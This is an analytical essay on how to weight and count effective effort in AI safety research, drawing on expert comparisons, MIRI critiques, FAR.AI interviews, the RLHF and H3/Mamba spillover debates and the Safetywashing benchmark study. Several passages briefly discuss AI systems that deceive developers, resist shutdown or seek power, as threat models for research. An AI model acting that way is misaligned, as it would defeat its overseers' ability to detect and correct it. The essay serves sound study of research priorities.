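Other researchers can judge the value of someone's work directly, but their judgements are very noisy. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers in effective altruism to compare 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory. Each researcher used an app to view two pieces at a time and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

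The app then calculated each piece's value by following different chains of comparisons back to a reference piece and taking the geometric mean of the results. For example, if three chains give values of 60, 20 and 25 times the reference, the piece is worth about 31 times the reference.

The researchers ranked the pieces in roughly the same order but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse judged the most valuable piece to be worth about 130,000 times as much as the least valuable. For Gavin Leech, whose model of academic contributions the previous section described, the ratio was about 4 trillion.

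Individuals also contradicted themselves. Multiplying Misha Yagudin's answers along a chain of comparisons implied that one piece was 400 times as valuable as another, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared them directly. In another case, one way of deriving the ratio gave 10 and another gave 50,000.

Leech defended very large ratios in the comments. He said a short wiki entry had 100,000 times fewer readers than the book *Superintelligence*, dealt with an issue more than 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying these gives a factor of 100 billion. The reasoning is sound if the three guesses are right, but errors multiply too. If each guess is three times too high, the result is 27 times too high.

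Linch Zhang, another participant, said he had very little intuition about what a piece of research had changed unless he had thought about it deeply. He thought most of the impact depended on whether a few specific things happened, such as one funder making a better decision after reading a report. Each participant spent only an hour or two, which may be too little time to find out.

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* describes a second exercise, which Sempere ran later in 2022 and which gave participants more time and a chance to talk. Six researchers valued nine AI safety grants made by Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Each researcher was supposed to make two sets of estimates, one by comparing pairs of grants and the other by comparing groups of grants with a common standard, a year's work by the alignment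 researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both sets side by side, they gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and guessed again.

Each estimate was a range that the person thought 90% likely to contain the true value. The two ranges that the same person gave for the same grant often didn't overlap. This happened in 9 of the 25 pairs that five researchers produced for five of the grants.

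After the discussion, the researchers mostly agreed. For one grant, all six final ranges included the values from 48 to 54, but one of those ranges ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which overlaps with almost anything. Sempere considers the agreement weak evidence of accuracy because it could have come from shared knowledge or from social pressure. He suggests comparing the estimates with those of people who weren't in the discussion.

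Anyone who uses this method to give a field a quality weight should ask the judges to compare the value of the work itself, then divide each value by the person-years the work took. Sempere instead asked for the value of each grant compared with what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for the same project, the grant may have been worth almost nothing, but the people on the project still count toward the effort.

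The time needed is manageable. The exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including the organiser's time. At that rate, comparing the 68 technical organisations in McAleese's list would take about 180 to 330 hours.

Experts could also compare different kinds of work, such as research and policy, which QARYs can't do. But their answers may reflect who the experts are. A critic of one survey complained that its respondents were close to indifferent between improving American AI policy by 5% and adding 13 technical AI academics. The critic thought the respondents massively overrated the alignment community relative to the US government.

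All these exercises depend on the judges recognising good research. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, contrasts direct evaluation, which judges research by whether it works, with "eigen-evaluation", where researchers judge one another and the opinions of well-regarded researchers count for more. Direct evaluation is difficult because nobody can yet test whether research will make a superintelligent AI safe. Under eigen-evaluation, if a field contains two camps that each rate their own members highly, the larger camp will tend to come out ahead, whether or not its work is better.

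For important decisions, Sempere prefers to write out the steps by which a project could reduce the risk and estimate each one. He tried this on GovAI, a research group on AI governance that was then at Oxford. He guessed a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it in that case. He also guessed that GovAI raised the chance of its going well from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three probabilities by this rise of five percentage points gives a reduction in risk of 0.16%. He reported 0.081%, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%, which the rise already accounts for.

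When he replaced the single numbers with ranges and changed his mind about one of them, the answer became 0.52%. This method is therefore no more precise than asking for comparisons, but it lets other people see which guess matters most and find mistakes. It takes too long to use on every person in a field.

### Whether weighted people add up

Adding up weights assumes that ten people with a weight of 0.1 achieve as much as one person with a weight of 1. This is reasonable for routine work, such as labelling data, but less so for research, because ten weak researchers may repeat one another's mistakes and never have the idea that one strong researcher would have had.

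Researchers of equal ability can also duplicate one another's work. Models of economic growth often allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. If the power is 0.5, a field needs four times as many people to make progress twice as fast. An estimator can still use an ordinary headcount, but has to assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress.

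One experienced alignment researcher argued more pessimistically in 2023 that researchers in the field don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Skilled newcomers with their own vision tend to start in a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. Assistants and operational staff might make a lead researcher about twice as fast, but not much faster. The researcher had tried several times to get people capable of leading research to work in the same direction, and failed.

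In a deliberately crude version of the argument, every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years. Starting a hundred approaches would then bring success no sooner than starting one. The researcher acknowledged that real approaches take different lengths of time, so adding people helps at least a little.

Several replies tried to show that pursuing independent approaches in parallel helps a lot. One pointed out that the opposite result depends on every approach taking exactly 30 years. Suppose instead that the time follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years, so that an approach that hasn't yet succeeded is equally likely to succeed in any given year. The first of n independent approaches will then succeed after an average of 30/n years, which makes ten people working separately as fast as ten people who divide one job perfectly between them.

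The truth probably lies between these two cases, because most research takes some minimum time. Suppose each leader tries a separate approach, which needs at least 20 years plus a random time that averages ten. The first success then takes 30 years on average with one leader, 21 with ten and 20.1 with a hundred. Adding a second leader saves five years, but adding the hundredth saves only about nine hours, so most of the benefit comes from the first few leaders.

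Another reply was that most approaches will probably fail, and nobody can tell which until someone has tried them, so more researchers raise the chance that at least one approach will work. If each approach has an independent 1% chance of working, ten give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63% and 200 give 87%. The second hundred approaches add less than the first, but they are still worth having.

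Others argued that failed approaches help too, because newcomers can read about them and start closer to a solution. One commenter blamed part of the problem on the field's culture, saying that academic journals force researchers to build on earlier work, while alignment researchers often prefer to reinvent ideas in their own terms. If that is right, the same people could achieve more by building more on earlier work.

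These replies make it unlikely that extra researchers are useless, but they don't justify a simple sum of weights if leaders and assistants do different jobs. Suppose a field has 20 leaders, and assistants can at most double the speed of each. The field can then do no more than 40 leaders would do alone, whether it has 200 assistants or 600. Once the leaders have enough help, another assistant adds almost nothing, while another leader adds at least the work of one leader alone and gives underused assistants more to do. An estimator who suspects a field works this way should count leaders and assistants separately.

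### Choosing a method

Someone comparing whole fields can usually give the average person a weight of 1 and estimate a weight only for the newcomer. The other methods are useful for narrower questions.

| Method | Data needed | Likely bias | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person counts as 1 | A headcount | Misleads people far above or below the average | Comparing fields |
| QARYs | Roles, and a rate of exchange for each | Follows the estimator's views about roles and topics | Comparing programmes that recruit researchers |
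| Publication records | Several years of output per person | Mistakes luck for skill and misses unpublished work | Estimating how widely researchers differ |
| Pay | Spending and a skilled wage | Favours skills that companies will pay for | Measuring one field's growth over time |
| Expert comparison | A few hours of work per item, from several judges | Noise, group pressure and shared opinions | Ranking a short list of projects |
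| Step-by-step model | An estimate for each step | One guess can decide the result | Making a single large decision |

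## Deciding what to do with research you think is useless

Some people who work on AI safety think that most research in the field does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If they are right, hundreds of people in the published headcounts should get a weight of zero, and the effective effort is a tiny fraction of the total. Other researchers agree that much of the work is wasted but would give a weight of zero to different work.

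### The case that almost nobody works on the real problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known version of the argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. In MIRI's 2025 edition, he writes that the field isn't making real progress and couldn't recognise it if it did. He thinks another billion dollars would produce "mostly noise".

Yudkowsky believes researchers pick problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and avoid harder ones where they would probably fail. He also doubts that experiments on today's AI can address the worst dangers. A system that behaves well only to deceive its developers might first appear when AI is capable enough to kill everyone. Researchers can create an imitation of that behaviour in a weaker system and train it away, but he expects the fix to fail in a far more capable one.

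Yudkowsky has separate objections to interpretability. Finding out that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people wouldn't show anyone how to build a more capable system that isn't. If developers trained a system until their tools no longer detected bad intentions, some of those intentions would disappear and others would become harder to detect. Still, he doesn't consider alignment unsolvable. In the original *AGI Ruin*, he said he wasn't claiming that any of these difficulties would defeat scientists who had 100 years and unlimited retries.

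Nate Soares, also of MIRI, reviewed the field's plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training doesn't. He asked whether each plan would help with that problem if it succeeded. In his view, about three approaches supported by MIRI addressed part of it, and one or two others might help if they went far better than he expected. Two more might make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved the central problem. At least nine assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. He thought most of the field, measured by hours of work, was "wandering off in some other direction".

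Soares gave researchers credit for aiming at the hard part even when he expected them to fail. He praised the people whose plans he rejected. He also wanted more interpretability research, though he thought it would probably only support some other solution. In *A central AI alignment problem*, a companion post, he said a big reason for his pessimism was that almost nobody was working on the most central technical challenges.

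Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current techniques. One reader summarised part of the argument as the claim that no alignment plan works even on paper.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) gave a similarly low estimate of useful effort. He thought far fewer people were working on alignment than outsiders assumed and that their research wasn't on track, but that the problem was solvable. A commenter on the essay took him to be saying that the field relied too much on theory and needed money, better machine learning talent and experiments much like those in ordinary AI research. The commenter thought Aschenbrenner was at least as confused about the difficulties as the people he criticised. If the commenter read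 him correctly, Aschenbrenner and Soares would both report a tiny effective total but would include different people in it.

These arguments also have different implications for adding another person or dollar. If Soares is right, a capable researcher who takes on the hard part joins a very small group. If Aschenbrenner is right, better talent and more money could achieve a lot. But if Yudkowsky is right that the field can't recognise progress, we should discount a typical new project as heavily as existing ones.

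### Replies from people who would keep more of the field

Paul Christiano agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people choose whatever is easiest to work on. He also thinks relatively few researchers focus effectively on the technical problems that matter most for existential risk. But he rejects several of Yudkowsky's reasons for dismissing whole lines of research.

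One is about learning from experiments. Christiano accepts that developers may have only one chance to align the first AI system capable of taking over, but he thinks they can learn something beforehand. Researchers can study small-scale examples of alignment failure, including deception, and they have standards for interpretability that they haven't yet met. If they solve deception, they can then study the problems it would have hidden.

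MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down. Christiano considers this weak evidence that no such formula exists, because society has put very little effort into alignment and MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

He also argues that an objection to one version of a technique doesn't refute the technique, because future researchers can choose a better version. He thinks Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic about interpretability and knows little about current research, although he agrees that it is hard and that many people are too optimistic. The possibility of a better version is a good reason not to give research a weight of zero, but it can't justify a high weight, since future researchers might make almost any technique work.

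Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work on training AI to be truthful was on Soares's list, replied that the project had never aimed to solve the hard part of alignment, but that it could help society handle difficult problems and attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise think about alignment. He agreed that more people should aim at the central problems, but he couldn't yet see those problems clearly and worried that a premature attempt would miss the point.

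Soares also criticised eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), an attempt to make AI models reveal what they know, because he expected the method to stop working after a sharp left turn. Someone replied that his criticism amounted to "you might not be able to solve ELK", which they found too vague to help. Soares warned that he wasn't giving full arguments and hadn't checked most of his summaries with the researchers. His post explains his view well, but giving research a weight of zero would take more evidence than it provides.

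Many researchers who prefer experiments think theory contributes least. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine of them thought the field relied too heavily on abstract arguments, and four extended the criticism to its research. One interviewee, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, thought past purely theoretical projects hadn't worked well and expected the same of today's. His examples included John Wentworth's research and infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how agents can reason about a world too complex for them to model. Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, were among the few people Soares had credited with work that might help with the real problem.

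In the same project, Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical work. He argued that theory was the best option when MIRI did much of it, because researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He now thinks the best work is all empirical. Someone who agrees with him could give theory a high weight in a count for 2017 and a low one in a count for 2026.

Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody there was available when the interviewer approached it. Complaints about theory may therefore be less common across the field than among the interviewees.

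### The 2025 headcount under different views

McAleese's 2025 list puts each technical organisation in a category. The rows for active organisations add up to 624 people, slightly more than the 620 he reports. The weights below are illustrative, and Soares, Garriga-Alonso and the others might choose different ones.

| Category | People | Only the hard part counts | Interpretability helps a little | Theory is useless | Evaluations matter more than interpretability |
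|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goals and reasoning) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other theory | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 98 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
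| **Effective effort** | **624** | **8** | **20** | **612** | **551** |

Someone who dismisses all theory removes 12 people from the count, or 2% of the total, while someone who counts only agent foundations removes 616, or 99%. They are equally dismissive of each other's work, but only the second person's judgment changes the neglectedness score, raising it from 6.4 to 10.2 on the 80,000 Hours scale. This 3.8-point increase is close to the four-point difference in which 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence.

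Agent foundations has also shrunk, to eight people. McAleese lists another ten at MIRI but notes that its technical work ended in 2024. Anyone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares's book may think the most useful work is now campaigning to stop companies building superintelligence, rather than technical research. McAleese's non-technical list has a total of 35 people at Pause AI, ControlAI and MIRI, which all campaign for this.

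A total as small as eight is sensitive to mistakes in the list. McAleese counted organisations, so he left out independent researchers such as Wentworth. Adding four missing theorists would raise the strict total by half, while adding four missing evaluators would barely change the other totals.

The categories are also rough. A third of the people are in the miscellaneous group, including 48 at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which largely train or house researchers who may follow any agenda. All 40 people at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, although the company does other safety research too. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Anyone who wants to weight agendas separately should first divide the largest organisations by team.

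### How far researchers disagree

In the FAR.AI interviews, even people who favour experiments differed widely. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer to a question about the most promising research, with six people in favour and two against. Four chose black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it.

Hubinger thought interpretability was the only way to rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra thought black-box evaluations could provide up to 85% of what was needed. She said interpretability might provide all of it after some breakthroughs, but there might not be time for them. She and Ryan Greenblatt, who studies ways to control untrustworthy AI systems, wanted more work on evaluations relative to interpretability.

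Not every interview covered every topic, so the six votes to two aren't a 75% approval rating. They also don't measure how much better one kind of research is than another. Greenblatt came closest to giving a number when he said that most of what people in AI safety do seemed to him about three times worse than it would be if they understood the situation better. Weighting everyone at one third would reduce the 624 people to 208, but it wouldn't change what an average newcomer adds.

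A February 2026 survey of 59 people who attended a meeting for leaders in reducing existential risk also found disagreement about priorities. On average, they leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2). Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, and the others towards spending less. When asked to choose up to three areas that should get significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

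The respondents were judging where to put additional resources, so that low ranking doesn't mean they considered the research useless. Some may have thought that technical work was valuable but already better resourced than advocacy or policy. They also disagreed about something more basic in their written contributions to the meeting. Some thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the models were more capable.

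One reader of the survey pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and guessed that they represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another said that MIRI, academic machine learning and the campaign for a pause held distinct views that the organisers' circle didn't represent. Opinion in the field therefore probably varies more than the survey suggests.

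Polling everyone in the field wouldn't solve this problem, because the largest camps would dominate the result. It would be better to ask a few respected people from each camp to rate every agenda, and to report each camp's answers separately.

Some low ratings may come from unfamiliarity. In 2022, two people tried to summarise what everyone in alignment was doing and left out most academic groups. One person in the discussion had read academic papers and websites for about two hours and could summarise the work but couldn't tell what motivated it. Others said academics had as much trouble with the blog posts where independent researchers publish. A rater who hasn't read an agenda's best work should leave its weight blank instead of giving it a low one.

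### Using probabilities instead of zeros

Even someone very pessimistic about a line of research can give it a small weight. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, for example, predicts that technical alignment research as a whole won't succeed in the time available, but supports some people continuing it because nobody can rule out a series of breakthroughs.

The simplest method is to multiply the people working on each agenda by the probability that it matters. Suppose somebody who shares Soares's view gives the eight people in agent foundations a weight of 1, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the other 616 are doing something useful. The expected effective effort is

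8 + (0.05 × 616) = 39

which is nearly five times the strict total. For the expected total to stay below 16, the chance that the other work matters would have to be less than 1.3%. Anyone who reports eight as the effective effort is therefore claiming to be almost certain that hundreds of other researchers are wasting their time.

Other people's judgements should affect these probabilities. Suppose you think there is a 2% chance that interpretability matters, and an equally well-informed researcher puts it at 60%. If you have no reason to trust your own judgement more, you could use the average, 31%. Ratings from people who work on interpretability should count for less if those people are only repeating one another's arguments.

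The probability that an agenda works should also be separate from how much it would achieve. Suppose evaluations have an 80% chance of providing Cotra's 85% of what is needed, and interpretability has a 25% chance of providing everything. Evaluations are then expected to provide 68% and interpretability 25%, even though interpretability would achieve more if it succeeded. (Cotra didn't give these probabilities.)

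An expected total can mislead someone choosing which agenda to join. Suppose there is a 20% chance that only agent foundations matters and an 80% chance that only the other work does. The expected effective effort is

(0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × 616) = 494

Suppose also that s, the value of a given proportional increase in useful effort, is 1,000 in both cases. A newcomer to agent foundations has a weight of 0.2, and a newcomer to the other work has a weight of 0.8. Multiplying each weight by s and dividing by 494 gives 0.4 and 1.6 units, so joining the larger group looks four times as good.

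But if only agent foundations matters, the other 616 people haven't used up any of its opportunities. A newcomer then joins eight people, not 494. The calculation should find what the newcomer would add in each case and then average the results:

- agent foundations: 0.2 × 1,000/8 = 25 units
- other work: 0.8 × 1,000/616 = 1.3 units

The smaller agenda is now about 19 times as good. The expected total gave the wrong answer because it mixed people who compete for opportunities in one case with people who compete for them in the other.

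The correct method doesn't automatically favour tiny agendas, because s can differ between the two cases. Soares expected the kind of MIRI research he thought useful to take a century at its recent pace, and he had spent a few years trying to solve the problem himself without success. If those difficulties are real, doubling the number of theorists may achieve much less than doubling the number of people doing useful experiments. The table shows how confident a newcomer should be that only agent foundations matters before joining it.

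| Value of doubling agent foundations if only it matters, compared with doubling the other work if only that matters | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.3% |
| A tenth | 11% |
| A hundredth | 56% |

These figures assume that the newcomer is as good as the average person in either group and that returns are logarithmic, which is doubtful for a group of eight. They still show that two people can agree on the probability and disagree about where to work because they differ on how hard the theoretical problem is.

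Estimators should assign probabilities to the assumptions that agendas share, as well as to the agendas themselves. Most empirical work assumes that current AI is similar enough to dangerous AI for the lessons to carry over. If three agendas each have an independent 50% chance of mattering, the chance that none of them matters is 12.5%. If all three depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being false, the chance that none matters is at least 50%. Soares said he would be more hopeful about a hundred mostly unrelated agendas pursued by two hundred people, even if he expected each one to fail.

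### When a weight of zero is justified

A weight of zero is reasonable if an agenda can help only under an assumption that evidence has shown to be false. But it is easy to overestimate how much an agenda depends on an assumption. Alex Turner, interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, said it was a mistake to think that training an AI with rewards necessarily makes it seek reward. If he is right, a project that assumes every such system will seek reward has lost its basis, but a project on detecting the systems that do seek it could still be useful.

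Repeated failure can also bring the weight close to zero, but only if the people who failed had a good chance of succeeding. Suppose an estimator gives an approach a 30% chance of working, and thinks a competent team would have a 30% chance of showing that it works within five years, if it does. After one team fails, the probability that the approach works falls to 23%. Five independent failures reduce it to 7%. If each team instead had an 80% chance of success with a workable approach, two failures would bring it below 2%.

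When Christiano objects to relying on MIRI's failures, he is objecting to assuming the 80% figure. An estimator should also check whether the later teams tried anything different, because five attempts at the same method may provide little more evidence than one.

The other good reason to assign a zero is that the research wouldn't reduce the risk even if it succeeded. An estimator can test this by assuming the project achieves everything it promises and asking what someone would then do differently. But outsiders may not see how the work would help, as when Soares judged Cotton-Barratt's work on truthfulness as if it were an attempt to solve alignment. It is therefore worth asking the researchers first.

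Sometimes researchers explain how their work could help with the problem, and the critic remains unconvinced. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were training image classifiers to ask for help with ambiguous pictures. Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger saw little connection between this and controlling an AI with far greater abilities. Armstrong replied that the experiments had improved his understanding of how to extend an AI's goals to new situations, and that he planned to move on to other systems, including language models. An estimator who shares Soares's doubts could give the work a small weight for a few years, then reduce it to zero if the later experiments were no closer to the problem.

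A weight of zero can also mean that the work is outside the question. Somebody counting only the people who study how to control an AI through a sharp left turn can leave out people who work on evaluations without calling their work useless, but the estimate of scale then has to cover only that part of the problem. It helps to record "out of scope" and "judged useless" separately in the published spreadsheet, so that a reader who disagrees with the judgement can add back the people whose work was judged useless.

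## Subtracting harm, including help to AI capabilities

Some AI safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or easier to sell. This side effect, called a capabilities spillover, could lead to dangerous AI sooner and leave safety researchers less time to prepare. People who worry about it think part of the field's effort should count as a negative number.

Michael Dickens raised this worry in a comment on the career calculator in Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026). He believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise, which sped up its development. In his view, researchers should have spent more time on theory that had no direct commercial use. He didn't name any projects, but others have argued in detail about two candidates, a training method behind ChatGPT and research into how AI models work inside.

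### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. The developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an AI system's actions are good, and he wanted researchers to work on that problem. But most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong later. He thinks getting the basic method to work made harder research possible, including on debate, where AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

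OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. By January the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to a Reuters report quoted in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

People disagree about how much of this success came from RLHF. OpenAI already offered a model trained to imitate highly rated answers, and it released one trained with RLHF a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano thought the difference between the two models was modest. He believed ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could talk to it on a simple web page, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

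One commenter, who worked with OpenAI's models most days, noticed a large improvement with the imitation-trained model and a much less clear one with RLHF. But another, who had tested the imitation-trained model in conversation, found ChatGPT plainly better. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed the training data at the same time.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released soon afterwards, behaved much worse than ChatGPT. Christiano's main critic in the comments believed, on the basis of an outsider's guesses, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. He concluded that RLHF was the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't.

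The Bing case is weak evidence because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Still, one commenter guessed that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers and much more to prevent terrible ones, which seems plausible. If so, tests of average quality would understate RLHF's commercial value, because a large company worries most about the terrible answers.

The two sides came closer to agreeing when they put numbers on the effect. The critic thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of investment, which Christiano at first found unreasonable. But the critic was counting total AI investment very broadly, at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that.

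He estimated that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards very advanced AI and because ChatGPT might have greatly intensified the race between companies. The critic also worried that having Google and Microsoft in the race would make regulation harder, which a count of weeks leaves out.

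These estimates cover all of ChatGPT. The critic attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano's "wild" guess for his own work on RLHF and early language models was a few tenths of a percent of AI progress over the period, or a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

### Interpretability and new model designs

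Research on how a model works could also help engineers design a better one. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post, describes H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language model design that the post's author considered the first real example of this.

Most language models use attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the computing this step needs. State space models instead carry forward a fixed-size summary, which takes less computing for long texts, but they had been worse at language.

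To find out why, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) tested state space models on small artificial tasks, such as recalling a word from earlier in a sequence. Earlier research had proposed that these tasks underlie language models' ability to learn from their prompts. Existing state space models struggled, so the paper introduced H3, which was designed to handle the tasks. It also sketched how attention solves one of them, adapting an explanation from Anthropic's interpretability research. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) reported in *H3* that the design could replace almost all the attention layers in a language model without reducing its quality. They built versions with up to 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

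The developers of Hyena, a later design, wrote that their work would not have been possible without research on the mechanisms of existing models. Acknowledgements like this are good evidence that interpretability influenced the designs, but they don't show how much longer the designs would have taken without it.

The case study's author didn't expect either design to bring powerful AI much closer, but took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously because of them. The author also thought interpretability was probably crucial for alignment and that keeping it private would greatly slow it down, but didn't conclude whether publishing was worth the risk.

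One commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to the best models, but warned against taking much comfort from this. Very few attempts to improve AI designs succeed at scale, so a short record without a major success is weak evidence, and a single success could have a large effect.

The evidence soon looked less reassuring. Mamba, another design in this family, matched the training efficiency of attention-based models in its developers' tests and needed much less compute to run. Its developers also cited interpretability as an inspiration. In 2024, an interpretability researcher who had considered such advances extremely unlikely to improve the best models said this argument now seemed substantially weaker. The researcher still didn't give interpretability much of the credit, because testing models on toy tasks was an old idea.

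*Mamba-3 Part 1*, published in 2026 on the website of H3's co-developer Tri Dao, traces over several years the use of the short convolution, a component that mixes information from neighbouring words and is now part of most high-performing models of this type. H3 used an early version inspired by Anthropic's research, but another design, RWKV-4, had a similar mechanism. Mamba-3 leaves it out because other parts of its design seem to do the same job, and putting it back made performance slightly worse.

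Interpretability therefore contributed to something engineers kept using for years, which is more than people expected in early replies to the case study. But RWKV-4 suggests engineers might have found it soon anyway. The Mamba-3 developers also expect future language models to combine layers like theirs with attention, so even a successful design in this family may only partly replace earlier designs.

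Another commenter on the case study thought interpretability did more harm than good, because both safety and capabilities researchers can use a discovery about how models work, but capabilities research is easier and has more people doing it. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make AI more capable may add little if there are already many, while a single workable method could be hugely valuable to alignment researchers who have none.

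The answer is right that the number of users doesn't determine the size of the benefit. But its argument still depends on interpretability producing something alignment researchers can use, and the first commenter could think of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability. Others in the thread suggested a few more.

### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared the scores of many models to find out how well standard safety tests separate safety from general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

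They used 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and analyzed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately. For each group, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that best captured the differences between models. This gave every model a single capabilities score, which accounted for about 78% of the variation among the base models and 71% among the chat models.

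The team then checked whether the models with higher capabilities scores also did better on safety tests. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' rankings on two measures. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if they are reversed. The team scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model, and treated correlations below 40% as low. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

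| Test, for chat models | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
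| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks often measure general ability or the computing used in training. Someone could improve a model's score on these benchmarks just by making the model bigger.

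The comparison shows that more capable models tend to score higher on some safety tests. It doesn't measure spillover, so it doesn't show that researchers who use those tests make AI more capable. Half the benchmarks also can't be treated as half the research, because some benchmarks are much more popular than others and a great deal of safety research uses none of them. The comparison left out interpretability and tests for hidden behaviours because those areas had no well-established benchmarks.

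When scores on a safety test correlate highly with models' general ability, work on that test could deserve a negative, near-zero or positive weight. If researchers raise the score by finding better ways to train any model, they may be speeding up AI, and a negative weight could be right. If the problem the test measures will disappear as models improve, their work is harmless but unnecessary and should get a weight near zero. A positive weight could be right if researchers use the test to compare safety methods on a single model, where differences in general ability can't explain the result.

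The Brier score, a measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows why the last possibility matters. Across chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it ranks models in nearly the same order as accuracy does. Ren and colleagues accept that it can work well for comparing ways to improve one model's confidence estimates. But they don't trust researchers to use it only for that, because researchers in related areas have gradually departed from similar rules.

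The negative correlations are more relevant to the harm from acceleration. More capable models flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. If safety research speeds up AI in general, it may worsen these problems while improving truthfulness and moral knowledge.

Ren and colleagues also warn that the correlations can change as developers adopt new training methods. They studied models from 2024 and earlier, so an estimator who wants weights for 2026 should repeat the measurement with current models.

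### Turning acceleration into a cost

Subtracting a spillover requires three estimates: how much the work helped AI development, how soon somebody else would have provided the same help, and how much harm each month of lost time does. Critics and defenders of the work often argue about only one of these.

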